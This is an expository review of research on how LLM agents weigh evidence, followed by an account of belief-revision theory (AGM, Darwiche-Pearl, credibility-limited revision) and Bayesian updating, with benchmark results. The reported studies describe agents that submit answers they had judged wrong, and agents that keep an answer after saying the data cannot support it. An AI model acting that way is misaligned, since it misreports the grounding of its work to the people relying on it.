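Ríos-García and colleagues examined how agents treat evidence in scientific work. They ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the openly available GPT-OSS-120B, more than 25,000 times in total. Each model worked in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning together with its tool calls. The other scaffold uses the structured tool calls that model providers offer.

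The tasks came from eight domains. Four mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three required it to form and test hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden network of resistors. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between these two groups. The best agents scored nearly perfectly on some guided procedures but stayed below 60% on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks. In a statistical model of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

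To study the reasoning itself, Ríos-García and colleagues took a sample of 626 trajectories, all from ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and then drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. The researchers searched these graphs for particular shapes. In 68% of the trajectories the agent had gathered evidence that it never used, in 71% it never revised a hypothesis, and in 26% it revised one after evidence had refuted it. Several independent tests of a single hypothesis appeared in only 7%. The three models differed a good deal:

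| Share of trajectories with this pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered but never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In some clear failures, agents gathered evidence but did not act on it. One agent retrieved a list of twenty candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without consulting the list. Another compared a real spectrum with the one its proposed molecule would produce. It saw a signal from three hydrogen atoms where there should have been six and concluded that its proposal was wrong, but still submitted it as the final answer.

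The percentages are harder to interpret. A trajectory counts toward the 68% if it contains at least one unused piece of evidence, so agents that gather more evidence are more likely to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls and performed best, yet it had the highest rate. The rate was also higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), although agents did better in the procedural domains. Likewise, an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had no need to revise it but still counts toward the 71%. Unresolved contradictions are a clearer fault, and they were much less common.

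The labelling may also push the figures up. Claude was instructed to add a link only where the text explicitly supported it and to leave it out if in doubt, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it. Three experts reviewed the labels for 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but checking existing links is a better test of whether they are correct than of whether any are missing.

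Giving agents better context did not reliably help. Ríos-García and colleagues started some runs with steps copied from an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve the results for procedures, but for the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, the agent improved only when it had nearly the whole solution.

### Changing the evidence behind an answer

Reading an agent's trajectory cannot fully establish whether its answer depended on the evidence. Two agents could behave identically on one dataset even if only one would have answered differently had the data been different. For this reason, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, test for dependence directly by changing the data and running the agent again.

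One study used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, with several edited versions of each dataset. Some edits only shuffled the data or renamed labels, leaving the evidence intact. Others removed the evidence for the correct answer, for instance by deleting the relevant gene. A third kind reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. Statistics chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had the intended effect. A correct answer counted as evidence-grounded only if the agent also changed it or flagged a lack of support when the evidence was removed, and switched to the newly supported option when the evidence was reversed.

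Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded in the evidence. After the evidence was withdrawn, 35% of runs stated that the question could not be answered from the data, but 84% of those runs gave the original answer anyway. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and still chose it as "the only option left". After the evidence was reversed, 61% of runs followed the new evidence and 30% kept the old answer. Agents running GPT-5.6 gave similar results.

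It can be reasonable for an agent to keep its answer when new data contradict it. Suppose an agent has odds of 99 to 1 for a well-established fact of biology, and the data are 20 times as likely if the fact is false. The odds are still about 5 to 1 in its favour, and the agent may reasonably suspect a labelling error. This defence is much weaker if the question is about what the supplied dataset shows rather than about biology in general. Zhang and Li reply that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, and that agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary (67%).

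They also tested the role of prior knowledge directly. In ten questions about genes, they replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, which left the numbers in the data unchanged. The Claude agents then behaved quite differently:

| Ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Correct and evidence-grounded | 39% | 69% |

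The agents could evidently analyse the data. Much of their failure to follow it seems to come from prior knowledge, although the codes also removed other cues. The withdrawal results depend more on the format, because someone who must choose can sensibly guess. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the agents chose the original answer less than half as often after withdrawal.

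Zhang and Li thus found agents that gave too little weight to relevant data. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested for the opposite error, being swayed by irrelevant data. Twelve models were asked whether the price of an asset would be higher on a later date, which is close to a coin toss. They could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models answered in 6.5% of cases when given no data, 14.8% when given two genuine past prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of genuine technical indicators.

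A separate experiment tested invented data on 24 combinations of asset and date. The models answered in 24.5% of cases with a short genuine panel and in 37.6% with a full genuine panel. When Aggarwal replaced every number in the full panel with values from another date, they answered in 36.8%. (Aggarwal describes the 24.5% in the results as the rate without a panel, but the description of the method shows that the models saw a few indicators.) The models had no way to detect the substitution, so they were not at fault for treating both full panels alike. It is questionable, though, that either full panel led them to answer more often, since neither had a likelihood ratio much different from 1 for the later price.

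The effect varied widely between models. Three Claude models account for most of it, with their commitment rate rising from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either full panel. Three other models nearly always answered and four never did, though one of those four mostly produced unreadable output. Aggarwal also defines commitment broadly, so an answer of 51% counts. In the first experiment, only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The panels affected whether the models answered far more than which probabilities they gave. Instructing the models to consider first whether the question was answerable cut the commitment rate from 54.0% to 10.2%.

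### Acting before the evidence is in

The models in that experiment only gave forecasts. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that take actions that change something, such as issuing a refund. It tests five models, each in two scaffolds, on a benchmark of 656 cases. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent must establish that this particular charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and what the amount is. Looking up another charge for the same amount does not count, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

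When the agents only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, wait or be blocked, they were right in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and scaffold. When they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take one action, they succeeded in 31% to 61%. Part of this gap exists because the second task is longer and has more ways to fail. But Lin and colleagues found that many failures came before the action, when agents either stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the required evidence. Agents that had the evidence usually carried out the action correctly. In further tests, some agents retrieved relevant information but acted without the decisive piece.

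## Giving up beliefs that are contradicted

An agent with decisive evidence against a belief must still work out what else to give up, and logic alone does not settle this. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts an example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. To stay consistent, this person must give up at least one of the earlier beliefs, but consistency does not determine which.

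The standard account of how to choose which beliefs to give up is AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It treats belief as all-or-nothing, so it doesn't use degrees of confidence.

### Belief sets and their changes

AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, which contains all its own logical consequences. If K contains D and "if D then C", it also contains C, along with trivial consequences such as "D or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". If Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X, then K = Cn(K). No real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has drawn the conclusion.

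Three operations change K in response to a sentence *p*:

- Expansion adds *p* and removes nothing: K + *p* = Cn(K ∪ {*p*}).
- Contraction, K ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer implies *p*.
- Revision, K \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision combines the other two. To accept that the service is up, the agent first removes D and then adds not-D. In general, with ¬ for "not":

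K \* *p* = (K ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

AGM theory does not prescribe one particular revision. It sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision should meet. The six basic ones are:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result is again a belief set | K \* *p* = Cn(K \* *p*) |
| Success | The agent believes the new claim | *p* ∈ K \* *p* |
| Inclusion | The agent adds only what follows from its old beliefs and the new claim together | K \* *p* ⊆ K + *p* |
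| Vacuity | If the new claim is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all | If ¬*p* ∉ K, then K \* *p* = K + *p* |
| Consistency | The result is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself | If *p* is consistent, so is K \* *p* |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent claims have the same effect | If *p* ↔ *q* is a logical truth, then K \* *p* = K \* *q* |

These conditions completely determine the result when *p* is compatible with K, but they determine very little when *p* contradicts K. Everything follows from a contradiction, so in that case K + *p* contains every sentence and any result satisfies inclusion.

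### Minimal change

AGM theory is based on the idea that an agent should give up no more beliefs than it has to. To remove a belief D from its belief set K, the agent considers the largest subsets of K that do not imply D. There are usually several, so it selects the best ones and keeps only the beliefs they share. Revisions built this way are exactly those that satisfy the six postulates.

Gärdenfors proposed that an ordering, epistemic entrenchment, should guide the selection. The more useful a belief is for explanation and inquiry, the more entrenched it is, and the more reluctantly the agent gives it up. Someone forced to choose between a law of nature and a single factual report should usually keep the law. With < for "is less entrenched than", a belief *q* survives the removal of *p* if

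*p* < (*p* or *q*).

This fits the import well, though it looks odd. "D or C" means "if the service is not down, the import must be cancelled anyway". So the agent should keep C after giving up D only if it holds that claim more firmly than D. The import agent had no separate reason to cancel, so it should give up C. It should keep V, because the sign-in server accepted the key, and that supports V whether or not the data service is down.

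None of this information is in the belief set itself. Suppose K is Cn({D, if D then C, V}) and the agent learns not-D. The six postulates allow each of these results, together with its logical consequences:

- not-D and V, which is the sensible outcome;
- not-D, C and V, so that the agent still cancels the import;
- not-D alone, so that the agent no longer believes its credentials are valid.

The last result comes from a rule that discards all earlier beliefs whenever the new claim contradicts any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even this rule satisfies the postulates. Rohit Parikh and others therefore added a relevance requirement. They divide a belief set into parts that share no basic sentences, and let a new claim affect only the parts that share a basic sentence with it.

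This protects V, but in the import example it also protects C. The sentences D, "if D then C" and V have the same consequences as D, C and V, so the belief set divides into three separate parts, one for each letter. By this test C is as unrelated to D as V is, because a belief set does not record that C was based on D.

An entrenchment ordering could supply the missing information, but Almeida and Casals point out that AGM theory gives little guidance on how to obtain one. Exact revision is also co-NP-complete, so every known method can take an extremely long time in the worst case.

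### Revising a list instead

A belief base lists only the beliefs that an agent holds in their own right. Everything else the agent believes follows from the list, and disappears when its support does. Let the import agent's base be

{D, if D then C, V}.

The largest part of this list that does not imply D is {if D then C, V}. Adding not-D gives

{not-D, if D then C, V}.

V is still there, but C no longer follows. The agent has no view about C until it finds another reason, so it doesn't conclude that the import should go ahead either.

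The same method handles a well-known objection to AGM contraction. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child at all. A reliable source later confirms that she did have a child. Under AGM, removing a claim from a belief set and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal, so the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter. With a base that lists the son and the daughter separately, giving up the claim that she had a child removes both beliefs, and adding that claim back doesn't restore them.

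Belief bases have their own weakness, because the result of a revision depends on how the agent wrote its beliefs down. The import agent saved D and C as two lines in its notes. The base {D, C, V} becomes {not-D, C, V}, so even a program that revised the notes perfectly would have left the cancellation in place. If the agent had instead saved a single line saying that the service was down although the credentials were valid, removing that line would have deleted V too. To get the right result, the agent has to store separate claims separately and keep the link between D and C, which is what truth maintenance does.

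### Several revisions in a row

Agents on long tasks revise their beliefs repeatedly, but AGM, the original theory of belief revision, does not fully specify how to do this. Friedman and Halpern explain in *Belief Revision* that an agent needs an ordering to decide which beliefs to keep, but an AGM revision produces only a new belief set, not a new ordering for the next revision. The AGM postulates therefore place almost no limits on how an agent revises its beliefs when a second piece of information contradicts the first.

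Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed to revise belief states, which contain the ordering as well as the beliefs. They added four postulates, in which K now stands for a belief state and ⊢ for "implies":

1. If *q* ⊢ *p*, then (K \* *p*) \* *q* = K \* *q*. Learning *p* first makes no difference if the agent then learns something more specific.
2. If *q* ⊢ ¬*p*, then (K \* *p*) \* *q* = K \* *q*. Learning *p* first makes no difference if the agent then learns something that contradicts it.
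3. If K \* *q* ⊢ *p*, then (K \* *p*) \* *q* ⊢ *p*. If *q* alone would lead the agent to believe *p*, it still does after the agent has learned *p*.
4. If K \* *q* does not imply ¬*p*, then neither does (K \* *p*) \* *q*. Learning *p* first cannot cause the agent to reject *p* on learning *q*.

(The equals signs mean that the agent ends up with the same beliefs, though perhaps not with the same ordering.)

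Suppose the import agent believes D and C, learns not-D in the afternoon, and later learns from the supplier that the afternoon's report was wrong and the service had been down all along. By the second postulate, the agent should then believe both D and C, as if it had never learned not-D. Its belief set from the afternoon is not enough to recover these beliefs. Not-D implies both "if D then C" and "if D then not-C", because an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true in this logic, so the belief set gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

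A belief state can preserve the difference by giving each possible situation a rank, which measures how surprising it would be. The agent believes whatever is true in all the situations at rank 0. In the method that Darwiche and Pearl used as an illustration, learning a new claim shifts all the situations in which it is true down together until the best of them has rank 0. It then shifts all the others together so that the best of those has rank 1. With V left out, since it stays true throughout, the ranks could be as follows:

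| Situation | At first | After learning not-D | After learning D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and C both true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D true, C false | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D false, C true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D and C both false | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the afternoon two situations have rank 0, so the agent believes not-D and has no view about C. But among the situations in which D is true, the one with C is still less surprising than the one without it, so when the agent believes D again, it also believes C again.

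These postulates still allow strange results. In another of Darwiche and Pearl's examples, someone sees an animal that appears to be a bird, notices that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal. Under the computer scientist Craig Boutilier's revision method, which satisfies all four postulates, this person stops believing that the animal is red.

Robert Stalnaker argued that the second postulate is also too strong, using a case discussed in *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013). Two coins lie in two boxes, and two witnesses report that both show heads. Two more reliable witnesses then report that both show tails. Finally, the most reliable witness reports that the first coin shows heads. This last report doesn't concern the second coin, so the listener should go on believing that the second coin shows tails. But the report contradicts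 the claim "both show tails", so under the second postulate the listener must reason as if they had never received that claim, and go back to believing that both coins show heads.

Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example leaves out the listener's knowledge that the coins and the reports are independent. They build a probabilistic model that includes this information and gives the sensible answer. They also concede that AGM theory has no guidelines for deciding what background information to include, so their defense of the postulate relies heavily on the judgment of whoever sets up the model. How the inputs are grouped also matters, because the postulate applies only if the two reports of tails count as a single claim. An agent that reads several results in one log file would need some way of separating them.

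### Should an agent accept whatever it learns?

The success postulate requires an agent to believe every new claim, however unreliable its source. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land at the same time. She may reasonably keep her belief after one trial.

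A defender of the success postulate can answer that revision starts only after the agent has accepted a claim, as Gärdenfors intended. This makes the postulate harmless but leaves open how an agent decides what to accept. Friedman and Halpern suggest separating a sensor's reading from the state of the world it measures. Similarly, an agent can accept that a status page contains certain words without accepting that they are true.

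Credibility-limited revision builds the decision into the theory. It uses a set of credible claims and a new operation:

K ? *p* = K \* *p* if *p* is credible, and K ? *p* = K if it is not.

The agent ignores claims that are not credible. In a related proposal by Makinson, the agent protects a set of core beliefs and rejects whatever contradicts them. In other versions, the agent accepts only part of a claim.

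Rejecting a claim outright may be premature, because an unlikely claim can become credible with more context. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) adapts the example of a person who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. The person ignores the claim, or puts it on hold, until they learn that the King visited a local school that day. The paper develops forms of revision that allow an agent to reject a claim by itself but accept it together with an explanation. All these proposals still require someone to specify what counts as credible. For an LLM-based agent, that would depend partly on the claim's provenance, which a bare sentence does not include.

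AGM revision also keeps a belief when a defeater undercuts it without contradicting it. For example, the agent may read that the supplier's server leaves surplus requests unanswered. This is compatible with D, so by vacuity the agent keeps D, although its grounds for D are now much weaker. Contraction could remove D, but AGM theory does not specify when to contract.

### A mistake or a change in the world

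AGM theory assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revision, in which an agent learns more about an unchanged situation, from update, in which it learns that the situation has changed.

Suppose the import agent knows that exactly one of D and L was true at eight o'clock. If it learns that the service was already down at eight, it should conclude that L was false, which is revision. If it learns instead that the service was down at nine, it should draw no conclusion about L, because the new fact concerns a later time. This second case is update. The agent can distinguish the two by attaching a time to each belief, so that "the service was down at eight" and "the service was down at nine" are different claims.

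Agents need both operations, because they observe the world and also change it. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2014) describes an agent that updates its beliefs after an action and revises them after an observation. Applying the two in sequence is not always enough. In the paper's main example, an agent dips litmus paper into a beaker to test whether the liquid is an acid. The action changes the colour of the paper, so the agent updates its beliefs about the paper. If it then sees red, it should conclude that the liquid is an acid and was one before the dip. If the paper stays white, the agent should question its initial belief that this was litmus paper. Hunter and Delgrande's method therefore translates each observation into a condition on the agent's initial beliefs, then works forward through the actions again.

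They assume that only the agent's own actions change anything, and that the agent knows exactly what those actions do. The import agent could assume neither. When the second account received its data in the afternoon, D might have been false all day, or the service might have been down in the morning and recovered. Either way, D no longer justified cancelling the next import, but only the first explanation gives the agent a reason to suspect L. Another request from the first account would have helped, since a further timeout would have pointed to the request limit. An agent that reads "The service is down" in a notes file, with no time given, cannot tell from that line whether it was wrong from the start or has become outdated.

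### Testing language models

An early test of belief revision in language models departs from AGM theory. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on short problems from a dataset called Belief-R. One problem begins with the premises that if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late. It then gets a third premise. "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library" should make the model withdraw its conclusion, because the library might close. "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library" should not, because it only gives another reason to study. The dataset has 1,074 problems of the first kind and 670 of the second.

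Even the best models averaged only about 50% across the two kinds, the same as a program that always kept its first conclusion. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

These results are hard to interpret as failures of logic. The premise about opening hours contradicts nothing, so in classical logic the conclusion still follows, and by the vacuity postulate the model should keep it. The model had to say what "necessarily" followed, which makes this strict reading natural. The expected answers came from human annotators, who took the premise as a hint that the first rule has exceptions. Belief-R tests whether a model recognises an undercutting defeater as people do. The models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

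*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios covering six AGM postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl. All the models did well on success (accepting new information) and consistency (avoiding contradictions). But they systematically violated inclusion and "preservation" (which *AGM-Bench* describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs).

The high scores for success are not entirely good news, given the objections to that postulate. A model that believes whatever it reads would also score well, and Sokol and colleagues found that models can give up even basic commitments without any evidence against them. The violations are more informative. Inclusion limits what an agent adds to its beliefs, so strictly, a model violates it by drawing conclusions that do not follow from its old beliefs and the new claim. Losing an unrelated belief such as V is a different fault.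 Penalising that loss is reasonable, but when the new claim contradicts the old beliefs, it is stricter than the basic AGM postulates, as the drastic rule shows.

Models made more serious errors when they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly. They held on to information that the scenario had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. In the import example, the first error would be keeping D and the second would be dropping V. The models trained for reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better at single revisions than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster over a series of revisions. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. If the pattern persists, tests of a single revision will overstate how well an agent will do when it has to revise its beliefs many times in one task.

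## Changing degrees of belief by the right amount

AGM theory cannot express that a timeout makes an outage somewhat more probable. Credences can, and Bayes' rule specifies how an observation should change them. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the earlier calculations, is the odds form of this rule. With E for the observation, it is

P(D | E) / P(¬D | E) = (P(D) / P(¬D)) × (P(E | D) / P(E | ¬D)).

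The left side is the posterior odds of D, and the first factor on the right is its prior odds. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) / P(E). The same formula holds for ¬D, and dividing the formula for D by the one for ¬D cancels P(E).

Suppose the agent's prior odds for D are again 1 to 4, and each timeout has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The timeouts are independent given the cause, meaning that once we know whether the service is down, one timeout does not make the next more probable. Stored copies are more common than in the earlier calculation, so a request from the second account has a 5% chance of succeeding if the service is down and a 90% chance if it is up. Its success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.9, or 1 to 18.

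| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds of D afterwards | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| First timeout | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Second timeout | 1.5 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Third timeout | 1.5 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Success from the second account | 1/18 | 0.047 | 4.5% |

Even after three timeouts, D is more likely false than true. The assumption of independence also raises the probability of D. If the second and third timeouts added no evidence, the probability of D would be 27% before the successful request and 2% after it.

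### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

Bayes' rule presupposes that credences behave like probabilities. The best-known argument that they should is the Dutch-book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent with a credence of *q* in a claim regards *q* as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. It will buy the ticket for *q* or less, and sell it for *q* or more.
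2. If the agent would accept each of several bets alone, it will accept them together.
3. If the agent's credences break the rules of probability, someone can put together a Dutch book from bets that it would accept.
4. It is irrational to have credences that commit one to a certain loss.

It follows that rational credences are "coherent", meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The third premise is a mathematical theorem. For example, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that the service is down and 0.5 that it is not. The agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the service is down, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends 1.10, gets back 1, and loses 0.10 whether or not the service is down.

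The first two premises are easier to doubt. Someone who dislikes gambling may refuse a fair bet, and having made one bet may make a person less willing to make another. Defenders often reply that the agent's real fault is valuing a certain payment of 1 at 1.10, which is a mistake even if nobody offers the bets. The argument covers only credences held at the same time. David Lewis extended it to bets at different times, to show that someone who knows an agent's rule for updating can exploit any rule other than Bayes'.

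A more serious objection is that no limited reasoner can be fully coherent. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, and on the usual view the same applies to mathematical truths. Someone who gives a credence of 0.1 to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is 7 is therefore incoherent, though 0.1 is sensible for anyone who hasn't calculated the digit. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has raised a related problem for language models, which is that they can't be ideally rational if the probabilities they state are sampled. Full coherence is therefore too much to demand, but an agent that puts 0.6 on D and 0.5 on ¬D is still at fault, since it could find the mistake by adding the two numbers.

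In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether models avoid such simple mistakes. In 30 scenarios, they asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting a rating of at least 95%, and looked for Dutch books in the answers. Each scenario tested whether the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives added up to 1, whether a broader event got at least as high a probability as a narrower one, or whether two descriptions of one event got the same probability. When each question came in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule more than half the time. When all the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave incoherent answers in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. A tiny discrepancy is enough for a Dutch book, so these rates measure how often the answers conflicted but not how badly. The difference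 between separate chats and a single chat still matters for agents that work over several sessions, because each session is in effect a separate chat.

### Predictable changes of mind

A coherent agent that plans to follow Bayes' rule cannot expect its credence in a claim to rise or fall on average. Before it sees the evidence, the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, equals its present credence. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

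The import agent's situation before it tries the second account illustrates the property. Its credence in D is 46%. It should expect the request to succeed with a probability of 0.54 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.05, or about 51%, and success would lower its credence to 4.5%. A failure, with a probability of 49%, would raise it to 89%. The weighted average is

0.51 × 4.5% + 0.49 × 89% ≈ 46%.

The agent can be sure that its credence in D will change a great deal, but it cannot expect the change to be upward or downward on average. If it expected to be more confident in D by the afternoon, it would already have reason to be more confident now.

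He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test that does not require knowing the right answers. They recorded a model's credence before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, and fitted a straight line:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × credence before + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A score of zero means the starting credence does not help predict the change. A positive score means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, the average change is 8 percentage points higher for a model that starts at 90% than for one that starts at 10%.

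They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models. The questions were forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o estimated the credence expressed at each step of the models' reasoning. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions (debates between two copies of a model gave less consistent results). The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructing the models to think critically made no clear difference overall.

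Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates are unlikely to have produced these scores. If it overestimates a starting credence, the next change will look like a fall, which lowers the score. It is harder to tell whether the starting or the final credence was wrong. Suppose a model's information warrants 80%, but it starts cautiously at 60% and then reasons its way to 80%. The score is positive even though the final credence is right. For forecasts, however, combinations with scores further from zero also had less accurate probabilities, which suggests that the drift often does harm. He and colleagues did not show such a link for paper decisions. They also excluded new outside evidence, so the scores cover only how models respond to their own reasoning.

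Bayes' rule also implies that the order of independent observations doesn't matter, because a product is the same in any order. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models only partly pass tests of these two properties, and the order of the examples in a prompt can change their predictions.

### Updates of the wrong size

The Martingale Score can show that updates are biased, but not how large each one should have been. One way to find out is to compare a model's updates with the likelihood ratios implied by its own probabilities. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this for models that had only been pre-trained. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They measured the probability the model assigned to each name, to the sentence "I prefer reading social observers"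 after each name, and to each name after that sentence. If the sentence is four times as probable after "Austen" as after "Shakespeare", reading it should multiply the odds of Austen by four.

Across 6,460 comparisons per model, the correlation between the logarithms of the expected and observed changes in odds ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger models almost always did better, and the correlation rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

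But all the models updated too little. The slope of observed against expected changes was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in the main comparison, whereas Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1. At a slope of 0.5, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would multiply the odds by only 3. Some of this shortfall may be measurement error, since noise in the expected changes would flatten the slope. The study tested no models above 15 billion parameters and none trained to follow instructions, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

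In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 statements of belief from Llama-3.1-70B about an opponent's poker hand and compared them with exact calculations that took the opponent's betting into account. The model's updates were three to six times too large and almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r ≈ 0.06). It seems to have changed its beliefs by roughly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak.

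It also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. That makes their odds more than nine times too low, and an agent that started with this error would keep it even if every later update were perfect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the updates of three model families moved further from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

Whether a model updates too much or too little may also depend on the type of evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that models' confidence responded roughly as Bayesian theory requires when the evidence was true, but not with other types of evidence.

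### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to criticism

The same model can change its confidence too little in one situation and too much in another. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude, then gave them advice and asked again. The advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half of the trials, the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. They still knew how confident the model had been in that answer, so they could calculate how much the advice should have changed its confidence.

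The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice was blank and its first answer was visible, it never changed its answer, and its confidence ended up 21 percentage points too high on average, even though seeing its own earlier answer gave it no new evidence about the city. The model wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In an easier task, it switched in 74.5% of trials when the researchers replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer.

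Gemma overreacted to advice that disagreed with its first answer. When that answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted if the advice disagreed, compared with 1.10 times as far if it agreed. When the answer was visible, disagreement still had about twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

The thresholds for switching show how large the error was. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy recommends the other. The odds for the first answer fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.7, or 63%, so the model should keep it. In general, it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched at much higher levels of confidence:

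| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a question with two options is no better than a coin flip, so its advice has a likelihood ratio of 1.

GPT-4o also showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview showed the bias toward keeping visible answers, but Kumaran and colleagues could not check its reaction to disagreement because they could not access its internal confidence values. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025. The two biases can also partly cancel out. When Gemma could see its answer and the advice disagreed with it, its final confidence was on average only 9 percentage points too high. Without the other conditions, this would have looked like a modest error.

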